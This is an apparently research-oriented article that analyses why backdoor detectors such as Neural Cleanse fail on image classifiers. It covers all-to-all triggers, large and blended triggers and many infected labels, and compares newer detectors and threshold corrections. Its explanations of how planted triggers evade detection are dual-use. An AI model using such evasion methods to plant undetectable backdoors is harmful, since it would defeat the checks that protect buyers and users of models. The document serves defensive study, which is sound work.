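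Hou and colleagues infected up to five labels and gave each label one or ten triggers. A neural network hid the triggers, which were greyscale photographs of the target class, inside other images. The average anomaly index stayed below 2 throughout. On the datasets with ten classes, five targets are half of the labels, so the median and MAD would be expected to fail even with visible triggers. But Hou and colleagues also attacked traffic-sign models, where five targets are only 11.6% of the labels, well within the limit that Wang and colleagues measured.

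The hidden photographs are a better explanation for those models. The network changes each image differently, so the defender has no fixed pattern to recover. When Hou and colleagues took the change made to one CIFAR-10 image and added it to another, attack success fell from 99.70% to 15.30% in a model with four targets. Without a shared pattern, the size of the planted trigger no longer limits the size of the recovered one.

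A faint trigger can keep the index low even when only one label is infected. *Checkerboard* (2026) spreads a weak pattern over the whole image and has a single target class. Neural Cleanse gave indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the penalty on mask size, which favours small local triggers over faint ones that cover the image. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) notes that Neural Cleanse assumes both a patch-like trigger and a single attacked label. Its attack violates both assumptions, so it cannot show how much each one matters.

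The network's architecture can also affect the score. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested four networks with 19 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using one infected label and a visible trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse separated the clean model from the infected one in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset. It flagged both models in two of the traffic-sign combinations and neither model in the other five. Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network had eight layers, so their limit of 8 infected labels may not carry over to deeper networks, where the test can fail with one infected label.

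## One trigger that sends each class to a different target

When an attacker plants a separate trigger in every label, Neural Cleanse still recovers each one and fails only when it compares the labels. An attacker can disrupt the recovery too, by training a single trigger that sends each class to its own target. In this all-to-all attack, the same sticker makes the classifier read a stop sign as a yield sign and a yield sign as a speed limit. In the version Gu and colleagues introduced, the trigger sends class $i$ to class $i+1$ and the last class to the first.

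This is harder for the model to learn than an all-to-one attack, because it has to recognise the original class as well as the sticker. When Wang, Tian and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a single-target attack succeeded 87.8% of the time, while an attack with ten targets succeeded 43.8% of the time. More poisoning closes most of the gap. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) poisoned 300 images per source class, and their small patches succeeded 99.7% of the time in all-to-one attacks and 91.4% in all-to-all ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of an uninfected model's.

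### Class pairs and the X2X family

All-to-one and all-to-all attacks are two cases of a family that Xiang and colleagues call X2X, where X stands for "arbitrary". An X2X attack has one trigger and a set of class pairs, each with a source class and a different target class. No class may be the source in two pairs, since a model can't give the same triggered image two labels, but several sources may share a target.

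An all-to-one attack pairs all the other classes with the same target class. A one-to-one attack pairs a single source class with a single target, and the trigger does nothing to images of other classes. An all-to-all attack gives every class a different target. Xiang and colleagues also test mixed cases such as "5to5", in which five of the ten classes have targets and the other five have none.

A model with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ pairs of source and target classes, and an X2X attack can use at most $K$ of them, one for each source. Attacks with a separate trigger for each label are not X2X attacks, because the trigger determines the target regardless of the source class.

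### Three infected labels and no small universal trigger

For example, a model could have three classes (stop, yield and speed limit) and a planted square of 16 pixels as its trigger. The square sends stop signs to "yield", yield signs to "speed limit" and speed limit signs to "stop". All three labels are infected, since the square sends some images to each.

Now suppose a defender runs Neural Cleanse on "yield". The search looks for a pattern that turns both stop signs and speed limits into yield signs. The planted square turns stop signs into yield signs but sends speed limits to "stop", so its success rate for "yield" is 50%, far below the 99% the search requires. The rate would be one in nine, or 11%, in a model with ten classes and about 2.4% in a model with 43.

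The table gives invented sizes for the smallest pattern that works on each class pair:

| Source class | To "stop" | To "yield" | To "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 16 | 52 |
| Yield | 48 | – | 16 |
| Speed limit | 16 | 55 | – |
| Universal trigger, at least | 48 | 55 | 52 |

The last row follows from a simple inequality. A pattern that works on every source class also works on the hardest one, so

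$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\ge\; \max_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{i\to t}$$

where $\delta_{i\to t}$ is the smallest change that sends class $i$ to label $t$. Each label has one easy source class, but a hard one sets the size of its universal trigger. If the recovered triggers had exactly the sizes in the last row, the median would be 52 and the scaled MAD 4.4, and the smallest trigger would have an anomaly index of 0.9.

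The search therefore fails because it looks for a universal trigger, which nobody planted. Even if the defender knew which source class to use for each label, the test would have no clean majority to compare with. The search would return the planted square every time, so all three norms would be 16, the MAD would be zero and no label would stand out.

A better outlier score can't compensate for the wrong trigger search, because the score is computed only from the norms that the search recovers. If an all-to-all attack leaves those norms looking like a clean model's, no function of them can reveal the backdoor. Knowing what norms clean models usually have can help when separate triggers infect most labels, but not when the norms look clean. In the three-class model, norms of 48, 52 and 55 would look normal.

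### Recovered norms with two to ten targets

In 2025, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured these norms on CIFAR-10, using a 3×3-pixel white square as the trigger and varying the number of target classes. With one target class, that class's norm was far below the others, and Neural Cleanse identified it. With two, five, eight or ten target classes, all ten norms were similar, and the test classified the model as clean.

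The case with two targets suggests that the trigger search fails before the median-absolute-deviation test does. Eight of the ten labels were clean, which left the test a large clean majority, and Neural Cleanse had detected up to three infected labels out of ten in the 2019 digit model, where each label had its own trigger. The search probably failed because the square sent some classes to one target and some to the other, so it was not a universal trigger for either.

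Patching every label worked in 2019 because the recovered patterns resembled the planted triggers. Here they probably don't, which also undermines the repair. Wang, Tian and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse's repair to models trained with 0.6% poisoned data. With five, eight or ten targets, the attack still succeeded 68% to 74% of the time afterward. With two targets, the average success rate was 30.3%, but the standard deviation over five runs was almost as large, so the repair evidently worked in some runs and failed in others.

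### The 2023 comparison of five detectors

Xiang and colleagues ran the broadest test of older detectors on this family of attacks, as a baseline for their own detector, UMD. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. For each attack setting, they trained ten classifiers with a small patch in random colours and ten with a faint X across the whole image. In the all-to-all attacks, they assigned targets at random so that each label was the target of exactly one class. On Imagenette, the patch mostly failed to produce a working backdoor in the all-to-all and 8to8 settings, so they dropped those models. This left 280 attacked classifiers, plus ten clean ones per dataset.

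The table gives the share of attacked models that each detector flagged, first for all-to-one and then for all-to-all attacks:

| Detector | Threshold set with labelled models | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | 55% / 30% | 85% / 35% | 85% / 15% |
| PT-RED | No | 55% / 45% | 65% / 55% | 60% / 0% |
| ABS | Yes | 90% / 20% | 35% / 10% | 100% / 70% |
| MNTD | Yes | 45% / 0% | 25% / 0% | 55% / 40% |
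| K-Arm | Yes | 100% / 45% | 100% / 75% | 90% / 80% |

Neural Cleanse's results on all-to-all attacks are even weaker once its false positives are counted. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 40% of the clean models but only 30% of the all-to-all models, so a flag was no evidence of an attack. On GTSRB it flagged 1 of 10 clean models and 7 of 20 all-to-all models, but with samples this small, a gap that wide would appear about 15% of the time even if the test flagged both kinds equally often. The 15% figure for Imagenette is hard to interpret because only ten all-to-all models remained there, and 15% of ten is not a whole number.

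The low score on all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 probably has a different cause. Half of those models used the faint X as their trigger, and Neural Cleanse can miss such patterns even with a single target, as it did with *Checkerboard*. Xiang and colleagues report results for the two triggers together, so the effect of each is unclear.

The smaller X2X attacks support the view that the trigger search fails while most labels are still clean. In the 2to2 setting on CIFAR-10, the attack used two class pairs, so at least eight of the ten labels were clean. Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of these models, half the rate for clean models.

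The other four detectors make different assumptions:

- **PT-RED** searches for a faint perturbation for each class pair, but its statistical test assumes a single target class. It flagged 80% of the clean GTSRB models, so its 55% on all-to-all attacks there means little.
- **ABS** looks for neurons that strongly raise one output, builds a trigger that excites them, and scores it by how many images it misclassifies. It assumes an all-to-one attack.
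- **MNTD** trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Xiang and colleagues trained it on examples of all-to-one attacks, and it missed every all-to-all model on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.
- **K-Arm** searches for a trigger for each target without assuming how many source classes it affects. It did best of the five on all-to-all attacks, except on CIFAR-10, where PT-RED matched it.

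ABS, MNTD and K-Arm have no rule for choosing a threshold. Xiang and colleagues used the test models' scores to choose thresholds that detected as many attacks as possible while limiting false alarms to 5%. For K-Arm, they chose a separate threshold for each dataset and trigger type. A defender with one suspicious model can't choose a threshold this way, so the results for these three methods are best cases.

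Xiang and colleagues suggest that K-Arm leads because it can recover the trigger of a one-to-one attack, and an all-to-all attack amounts to several one-to-one attacks that share a trigger. If so, a defender should start by changing the search to look for triggers that send one class to one target.

### Searching one class pair at a time

In the 2019 *Neural Cleanse* paper, Wang and colleagues proposed running a separate trigger search for every pair of source and target classes, using only images of the source class, and then applying the same outlier test to the $K(K-1)$ resulting norms. They intended this to detect partial backdoors, in which the trigger works on some source classes but has no effect on the others.

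In principle, scanning each class pair repairs both failures. For each infected pair, the recovered trigger is again no larger than the planted one. Most pairs are also clean again, because an all-to-all attack infects only $K$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs. That share, $1/(K-1)$, is 11% with ten classes and 2.4% with 43, and it reaches half only with three or fewer classes. The scan doesn't restore the clean majority when each label has its own all-to-one trigger, because then every class pair is infected.

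The evidence for the pairwise scan was limited. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in one class pair of an MNIST model, and the scan detected it. They left further evaluation to future work.

A one-to-one attack may also be easier to detect than an all-to-all one. Xiang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models with a single infected pair and found that the trigger often sent other classes to the same target, in several cases more than 80% of the time. This "collateral damage" makes the trigger closer to a universal one, which helps a defender. All-to-all training counteracts it by teaching the model to send every other class to a different target.

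The required success rate needs adjusting too, since a planted all-to-all trigger may work on only about 91% of images. Xiang and colleagues therefore set it at 90%.

Searching every pair of classes is practical when there are few classes. Xiang and colleagues' detector also does this, and the search accounts for most of its running time. On one graphics card, the detector took about 0.3 hours for the 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 and 2.5 hours for the 1,806 pairs of GTSRB. The face-recognition model with 1,283 labels has more than 1.6 million pairs, which would take about three months at the same time per pair as GTSRB.

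Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of $K$ to a factor of $\log K$, but give no details. If the algorithm tests each half of the source classes together and discards the half that gives a large trigger, it seems unlikely to work on an all-to-all attack. Only one source class leads to each target, so both halves would give large triggers until the search had narrowed to single classes.

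*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gets good results with a similar search. It uses images from one source class at a time and scores each recovered trigger by its success rate instead of comparing sizes. In tests on all-to-all attacks with two subtle triggers, one that slightly warps the image and one that adds faint noise, these scores separated attacked from clean models perfectly on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues say that outlier-based detectors fail on all-to-all attacks because several labels have small triggers. This explanation applies to a search limited to one source class. In the universal search that Wang, Tian and colleagues ran, no label had an unusually small trigger.

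Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look for anomalies in the weights of the network's final layer instead of recovering triggers. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models, they detected 97.17% with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. These rates pool all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. The method takes about a millisecond per model. By their account, Neural Cleanse's ordinary search, with one trigger per label, takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

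### Small triggers in clean models

Some class pairs have small triggers even in a model that nobody attacked, which is a more serious problem for the pairwise scan than the computation it requires. These triggers are called natural or intrinsic backdoors, and they exist because some classes resemble each other. For example, a few extra strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, fewer than a 1 would need.

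A universal search largely hides these differences, because the hardest source class sets the size of each label's trigger. The pairwise scan exposes them by measuring a separate norm for each pair of source and target classes, from very easy pairs to very hard ones. It also produces many more norms, 90 instead of ten for CIFAR-10. Even without a backdoor, the smallest of 90 widely varying norms is likely to look like an outlier.

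Xiang and colleagues applied a plain MAD test to the trigger sizes of all class pairs. It flagged every attacked CIFAR-10 model in four X2X settings, but it also flagged all ten clean models. Raising the nominal confidence level from 95% to 99.9% did not change these results, even though their formula then gives a threshold of about 4.2 for 90 pairs, compared with 2 in Neural Cleanse.

Some of the false alarms may have occurred because they ran the test on the reciprocal of each trigger's norm, which stretches the differences between small triggers. Using the norms themselves might have produced fewer false alarms. They also note that an even higher threshold could separate the clean models from the attacked ones, but a defender would need models known to be clean or infected to find that threshold.

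Natural backdoors can affect whole labels as well as single pairs. Popovic and colleagues ran their detector on MNIST models from a public competition, some of which had all-to-one triggers as large as 10 by 10 pixels in 28-by-28 images. A pattern that large can redraw the digit. The triggers recovered from clean models clustered in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and all the detector's wrong predictions of the target label were the digit 8. In clean models trained on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the detector also predicted one class more often than the others.

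Wang and colleagues consider it a useful warning, not an error, when Neural Cleanse flags a clean label, because such labels are more vulnerable than the rest. Popovic and colleagues treat any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. This view is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how easily someone could fool the model. But a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model can't use a test that flags every clean CIFAR-10 model.

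## Triggers made large enough to look ordinary

An attacker can also defeat the size comparison with one ordinary backdoor in one label. Almost all the labels are then clean, so the median and MAD remain reliable, and the search is designed for this kind of trigger. The test misses the infected label only if its recovered trigger is about as large as those of clean labels. The obvious way to try this is to plant a bigger trigger.

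Enlarging the planted trigger can enlarge the recovered one, but not if a few pixels in one corner are enough to activate the backdoor. On the released traffic-sign model, the test flags norms below about 38. If the clean norms stayed the same, a planted 6×6 square would still be detected, because it covers 36 pixels and the smallest working trigger can't be larger than that. A 7×7 square covers 49 pixels and could escape, but only if activating the backdoor takes the equivalent of at least 38 of them.

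### Growing a white square on traffic signs

In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues tested white-square triggers in traffic-sign models, ranging from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%). The recovered triggers grew with the planted ones. Once the squares exceeded 14×14, the infected label's norm could no longer be distinguished from the clean norms, and the anomaly index, again averaged over ten rounds, fell below 2.

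A 14×14 square covers 196 pixels, about five times the released model's cut-off of 38 and three times its median norm of 64. The cut-off and the 14×14 limit come from different models, so the factor of five is only a rough guide. But unless the clean labels in the size experiment needed far larger triggers than those in the released model, the search must have found a trigger much smaller than the planted square. Detection at most of the sizes tested therefore probably depended on this shrinkage and not on the upper bound.

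The recovered trigger was also 70% smaller than the planted one in PubFig and 91% smaller in Trojan Square. For the three smallest planted triggers, of 16 to 25 pixels, it was only 8% to 25% smaller. Large triggers may contain more pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, though the models also differ in image resolution and, for Trojan Square, in attack method.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the penalty on size then removes redundant pixels. Cropping experiments support this. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained nine models with everyday objects as triggers, such as a tennis ball, a rainbow and a butterfly, then showed the models only the middle of each object. With 64% of the object left, the attacks succeeded 40% to 96% of the time, and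 with 36% left, 21% to 73%. Both ranges fall below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, but its optimiser can pick the most effective pixels and recolour them, while the cropping always kept the centre.

Popovic and colleagues also found that the textures they recovered from CIFAR-10 models barely resembled the planted ones, yet usually produced a higher attack success rate. They conclude that planting one trigger also creates others of various sizes and textures. An attacker who enlarges the planted square doesn't control the size of the smallest one.

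### Clean labels set the limit

The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse could detect covered 39% of the image in YouTube Face (about 1,000 pixels) and 18% in the digit model (about 140 pixels). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the clean labels. If clean labels need large triggers, an infected label's trigger can be fairly large and still stand out. They expect the trigger norms of clean labels to rise with the number of labels, which makes sense because a universal trigger then has to override more kinds of image.

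The first part of this explanation follows from the arithmetic, because raising every clean norm raises the cut-off. The evidence about the number of labels is weaker. The traffic-sign model has 43 labels and the digit model has ten, but their limits are almost the same (19% and 18% of the image). YouTube Face has many more labels, but it also differs in its images and network.

A later comparison doesn't fit the pattern either. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse on models whose triggers were small or large white squares. On TinyImageNet (200 classes), it detected 63% of the models with small squares but only 18% of those with large ones. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the models with large squares tended to score lower than clean models. On CIFAR-10 (ten classes), performance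 dropped sharply only when the squares exceeded 12×12 pixels. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to how large a trigger the test can detect.

The cut-off lies two scaled MADs below the median, so it depends on the spread of the clean norms as well as their typical size. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that a clean class with strong or unusual features can produce a detection statistic comparable to the target class's. Its method penalises the search for using a class's own features, so that the result depends more on the trigger. This should help most when a large trigger has already brought the infected label's norm close to the clean ones.

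### Large triggers that people may not notice

A larger trigger is easier for a person to see, and Wang and colleagues rely on this as a second line of defence. That constrains an attacker who has to stick a patch over a fifth of a stop sign in public. But an attacker who supplies a finished model never has to show the buyer the poisoned training images, and an image uploaded to an automated system may reach the classifier without anyone seeing it.

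A large trigger can also be a natural part of the scene. Popovic and colleagues tested models that misclassified photographs of rams only when the animal stood in a green meadow. Neural Cleanse detected none of them, but this is weak evidence that the meadow's size hid the backdoor. The backdoor affected only one source class, and on the same dataset Neural Cleanse also missed every model in which an ordinary patch affected only one source class.

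Triggers described as large in recent work can be well below the 2019 limit. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used 7×7 squares on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the area of a 14×14 square. Its defence, TRIM, checks incoming images instead of the model. It repaints one region at a time and removes any region whose repainting changes the prediction. TRIM cut average attack success from 97% to about 1%. But by default it skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably contain the main object, so it could miss a trigger that large.

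Faint patterns spread over the whole image avoid much of the trade-off between size and visibility. The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how noticeable such a trigger is, and so is the mask norm, which sums opacity over the whole area. A pattern blended into a 32×32 image at 10% opacity has a norm of 102, more than six times that of an opaque 4×4 sticker, although a person would probably notice the sticker first.

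A blended trigger may be large enough to evade the test, but the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovers may be smaller than the one the attacker used. When *CLIP-Inspector* applied Neural Cleanse to CLIP models with a blended trigger, the recovered mask had an average norm of 575, compared with 9,875 for clean models. In a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, which draws mostly on earlier measurements, Neural Cleanse detected 68% to 100% of models with blended triggers, depending on the dataset.

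It detected only 13% to 51% of models whose trigger was a colour filter. A filter is harder for the search to reproduce. The filter used on handwritten digits turns each brightness $x$ into $1-x$, which no mask between 0 and 1 can do with a fixed pattern. The search can still find some other pattern that exploits the backdoor.

A detector that doesn't compare trigger sizes can still miss these backdoors. The faint pattern in *Checkerboard* also evaded DeBackdoor, which evaluates a recovered trigger by its success rate. The best triggers DeBackdoor found for the true target had success rates of only 7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on the 100-class ImageNet set.

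### How much a small patch can achieve

To detect large visible triggers, a defender can fix the size of a patch and measure the largest fraction of images that such a patch can cause the classifier to mislabel. Xiang, Miller and colleagues call this the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. They expect a small patch to work for an infected class pair even when the planted object is bigger, because part of the object is often enough to trigger the backdoor. A patch of the same size should cause far fewer errors for a clean pair.

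The test has four steps:

1. The defender picks a source class $s$, a target class $t$ and a square of width $w$, and puts the square in the same place on every clean image of class $s$.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the colours inside the square to maximise the probability that the model gives to $t$. The mask stays fixed, so there is no size penalty to tune.
3. The defender records the share of images that the finished patch sends to $t$:

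$$\rho_{stw} = \frac{\text{images of class } s \text{ that the patch sends to } t}{\text{all images of class } s \text{ used in the search}}$$

4. After repeating this for $L$ widths and every class pair, the defender averages over the widths and takes the highest average:

$$\rho^* = \max_{(s,t)} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{w}\rho_{stw}$$

The model counts as infected if $\rho^*$ exceeds a chosen threshold, and the pair with the highest average is the suspected source and target. No label has to be unusual compared with the others, so the test doesn't need most labels to be clean.

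Xiang, Miller and colleagues used widths between 8% and 22% of the image's width. On a 32×32 image, these are squares from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels, the largest covering less than 5% of the image. They tested nine infected models and their clean counterparts on five datasets. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the infected models from the clean ones, and the test identified the correct class pair in every infected model. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine, even though they tuned its size penalty for each attack.

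That comparison doesn't show how much fixed patches improve detection of large triggers, because each attack had only one source class and the universal search in Neural Cleanse isn't designed to find such attacks. In three further models the trigger worked on every source class, and the patch test detected all three, but Xiang, Miller and colleagues give no Neural Cleanse results for them. The most relevant case is the rainbow, which they chose to represent large triggers. Its detection suggests that a small patch can reproduce enough of a large pattern to activate the backdoor. The same property makes triggers shrink in Neural Cleanse, so a backdoor that responds only to an entire large trigger could evade both tests.

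The test also assumes that the backdoor works anywhere in the image, which was true of these models because the objects appeared in different places during training. When the training images always had the butterfly in the bottom left corner, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time there, but only 14.4% one column to the right and 4.1% at random positions. Xiang, Miller and colleagues argue that attackers will avoid fixed positions because they make the attack fragile. But someone who edits image files can place a trigger exactly, and the white squares in the Neural Cleanse experiments had fixed positions. A patch search in another corner might miss a backdoor that depends on position.

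Even when looking for larger triggers, the defender has to keep the patch smaller than the objects in the images. Otherwise, the search can produce an image of the target class, which fools even a clean model. This is why DeBackdoor did worse on the digit models with large patches, where the probability that an infected model scored higher than a clean one was 0.9, compared with 1.0 for patches on the other three datasets. When Popovic and colleagues allowed large enough patches, the success rate approached 100% even for clean models.

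Too few images can cause false alarms in a similar way, since a patch that fools five images is easier to find than one that fools 200. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Xiang, Miller and colleagues found a clear gap between the clean and infected models with more than ten images per class, but with fewer images, the clean model's misclassification rate quickly approached 100%. The test also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Testing five widths requires 450 searches for CIFAR-10 and 49,500 for CIFAR-100.

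### A probe that varies size and strength

The adaptive probe of Wang, Shi and colleagues makes small changes that push each image away from its correct class, without steering it towards any particular class, and checks whether the resulting predictions lean towards one label. In an infected model they often lean towards the attacker's target. The defender doesn't have to choose one range of sizes, and the probe, like the maximum-margin statistic, doesn't rank labels by trigger size.

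The probe starts with the whole image and lets each colour value change by at most 4 out of 255. The share of images that the model then misclassifies becomes the target for later rounds. If no label stands out, the probe keeps the half of the pixels to which the model's loss is most sensitive and allows larger changes there until the misclassification rate is close to the target. It repeats this until less than 3% of the image remains. The early rounds suit faint patterns over the whole image, and the later ones suit small opaque patches.

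The strength of the image changes has to increase gradually. When Wang, Shi and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 32 out of 255, they could make a model misclassify almost every image, and the useful bias towards the target class disappeared.

The table shows the share of infected models that each method detected, first for Neural Cleanse and then for the probe. Each figure comes from 60 infected models with one target label.

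| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small white square | 90% / 97% | 100% / 98% | 63% / 73% |
| Large white square | 73% / 93% | 92% / 93% | 18% / 48% |
| Blended, less transparent | 97% / 98% | 92% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Blended, more transparent | 58% / 98% | 93% / 100% | 80% / 98% |

The probe's clearest advantage is on blended patterns. On large squares, it does much better than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, but the difference on GTSRB is one model out of 60, and on TinyImageNet it still misses about half. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 24 models per trigger size, its lowest detection rate for squares of up to 14×14 pixels was 62.5%, or 15 models.

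These results also depend on thresholds that a defender may not know how to set. The probe applies the MAD to the model's output probabilities instead of trigger norms. Wang, Shi and colleagues used a threshold of 3.5 for CIFAR-10, 6.5 for GTSRB and 10 for TinyImageNet. The probe flags a model if any round exceeds the threshold, so a clean model has several chances to cause a false alarm. If an attacker infects many labels, the predictions may lean towards several of them at once, which could mask the outliers as it does in Neural Cleanse.

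## Corrected thresholds and other tests that compare labels

Neural Cleanse flags a label when its trigger norm lies more than two scaled MADs below the median. If clean norms followed a normal distribution, about one clean label in 44 would fall that far below by chance. That is a low rate for a single label, but the defender tests every label, and one flag is enough to condemn the model. With $N$ independent clean labels, the probability of at least one false flag is

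$$1 - \Phi(2)^N$$

where $\Phi(2)$, about 0.977, is the probability that a given clean label escapes. This comes to 21% for ten labels and 63% for 43. In a model with 1,283 labels, the defender should expect about 29 false flags.

Wang and colleagues got 23 false flags in their infected YouTube Face model, and nine with the faster search, but the agreement with 29 is probably a coincidence. In the clean version of the model, which has just as many labels, even the smallest trigger had an index below 2. If the norms were normally distributed, the chance of that would be less than one in a trillion.

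Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, ran Neural Cleanse on clean models from four datasets, with ten models for TinyImageNet and 30 for each of the others. The table compares their false alarms with the calculation:

| Dataset | Labels | Calculated chance of a false flag | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 43% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90% | 47% |
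| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99% | 70% |

With ten labels, the measured rate is about twice the calculated one. A MAD computed from ten norms is often too small by chance, which makes ordinary norms look extreme. With more labels, the measured rates are lower than the calculated ones. This is probably because trigger norms can't be negative and have a long tail of large values, so fewer of them lie far below the median than in a normal distribution.

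These rates are a rough check, because Wang, Xiang and colleagues tuned the older detectors' thresholds and gave the search only one to ten images per class. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) found false alarms in 1 to 7 of 25 clean CIFAR-10 models (4% to 28%), depending on how they set up the search.

### A threshold that depends on the number of labels

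To keep the chance of any false flag at $\beta$, the defender needs a threshold $c$ for which $\Phi(c)^N = 1-\beta$. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \Phi^{-1}\big((1-\beta)^{1/N}\big)$$

For a 5% chance of flagging any label in a clean model, the threshold is about 2.6 with ten labels, 3.0 with 43 and 3.9 with 1,283. Xiang and colleagues also adapt the confidence threshold to the number of classes in their 2023 detector, UMD.

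In the released traffic-sign model, the corrected threshold lowers the cut-off norm from 38 to about 24. Label 33 has a norm of 16 and an index of 3.65, so the test still flags it. But fewer infected labels are now enough to defeat the test, because each one widens the MAD and the defender multiplies the MAD by 3.04 instead of 2. If all the infected labels had label 33's norm, the earlier large-sample calculation implies that the test would flag them with up to four labels infected, compared with 11 at a threshold of 2.

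Raising the threshold can reduce detection less when there are fewer labels. In the invented ten-label model, the index was 2.80 with three infected labels and 1.94 with four, so the test detects the infected labels in the first case and misses them in the second, whether the threshold is 2 or 2.6.

In YouTube Face, the corrected threshold would have missed the backdoor, because the infected model scored 3.91 and the threshold for 1,283 labels is 3.94. The clean model scored below 2, so such a strict threshold was unnecessary. The formula overcorrects when the lower tail of the clean norms is shorter than a normal distribution's, and a defender who has only the suspect model can't easily check whether the tail is shorter.

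No threshold helps if clean and infected models have the same scores. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis compared the highest anomaly indices of 25 clean models with those of 25 models whose backdoor affected one source class, and no threshold separated the two groups. The search for a universal trigger had failed to distinguish them before any threshold was applied.

### Measuring the spread from small norms only

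A few clean labels with very large trigger norms can widen the MAD enough to hide a backdoor. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) gave the defender as little as one image per class and found that the search sometimes failed to find a small trigger for a clean label. They say the resulting large norms cause false positives. A test that flags outliers in both directions would produce them, but Neural Cleanse ignores large outliers, so the main harm there is a missed backdoor.

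Their remedy is to measure the spread using only the norms below the median. They replace the MAD with the median distance of these norms from the overall median. The two measures are equal for a symmetric distribution, so the factor 1.4826 still applies.

Suppose ten labels have norms of 12, 55, 60, 63, 66, 70, 120, 150, 200 and 300, and the label with norm 12 is infected. The median is 68. The ordinary scaled MAD is 48.2, which gives the infected label an index of only 1.2. The one-sided estimate uses only the five norms below the median, which are 2, 5, 8, 13 and 56 away from it. The median of those distances is 8, or 11.9 after scaling, which raises the index to 4.7, and the test finds the backdoor.

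Using only the lower half makes it easier for infected labels to mask one another, because they all fall in that half. Ten infected labels out of 43 are 23% of all labels but almost half of the 21 below the median. Once a quarter of all labels are infected, the typical distance in the lower half is the infected labels' distance, and their index drops to about 0.67. The one-sided test therefore needs more than three-quarters of the labels to be clean, whereas the ordinary MAD breaks down only when half are infected.

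Both tests fail before those limits. In the ten-label model used earlier to illustrate masking, the ordinary test detects three infected labels, while the one-sided test detects two but not three. For the traffic-sign model, the large-sample calculation lowers the limit from 11 infected labels to 8 at the same threshold of 2. Guan and colleagues give no separate detection rates for the change, so how often it helps in practice is unmeasured.

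### From trigger sizes to p-values

Instead of counting MADs, a defender can estimate how clean trigger sizes are distributed and calculate how surprising the smallest one is. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis did this for faint perturbations added to an image, in the detector that later papers call PT-RED. They describe a slightly different version in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which works as follows for a model with $K$ classes:

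1. For every class pair, the defender finds a small perturbation that sends most images of the source class to the target class. They measure its size $d$ and take the reciprocal, $r = 1/d$. A planted trigger now produces an unusually large value instead of one close to zero.
2. The defender picks a candidate target class $c$ and sets aside the $K-1$ reciprocals of the pairs that lead to it.
3. They fit a null distribution, which describes the values to expect without an attack, to the remaining $(K-1)^2$ reciprocals. They use a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a long right tail.
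4. They take the largest reciprocal they set aside, $r_{c,\max}$, and calculate the probability that the largest of $K-1$ clean values would be at least as large:

$$p_c = 1 - G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K-1}$$

where $G_c(r)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r$.

5. After repeating this for every class, they take the smallest result, $p_{\min}$, and correct for having tried $K$ classes:

$$p = 1 - (1-p_{\min})^K$$

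The model counts as infected if $p$ is below 0.05, and the class with the smallest $p_c$ is the suspected target.

The last two steps build in the correction for multiple tests. With ten classes, the test reports a backdoor only if, under the fitted distribution, a clean value has less than about a 1 in 1,750 chance of exceeding the largest reciprocal. The earlier threshold formula gives the same probability for $N = 90$, the number of class pairs. With 43 classes, the probability is about 1 in 35,000. The defender fits the distribution to only 81 values with ten classes and 1,764 with 43, so the verdict depends on whether a Gamma distribution describes a part of the tail where there are few or no data.

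In the version for classifiers that are already trained, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis set aside the $K-1$ largest reciprocals, whatever their targets. Some of these may be clean, so fitting an ordinary distribution to the rest would make the clean tail too short. They instead fit the smaller values as a sample truncated at the top, then extend the fitted curve past the cutoff.

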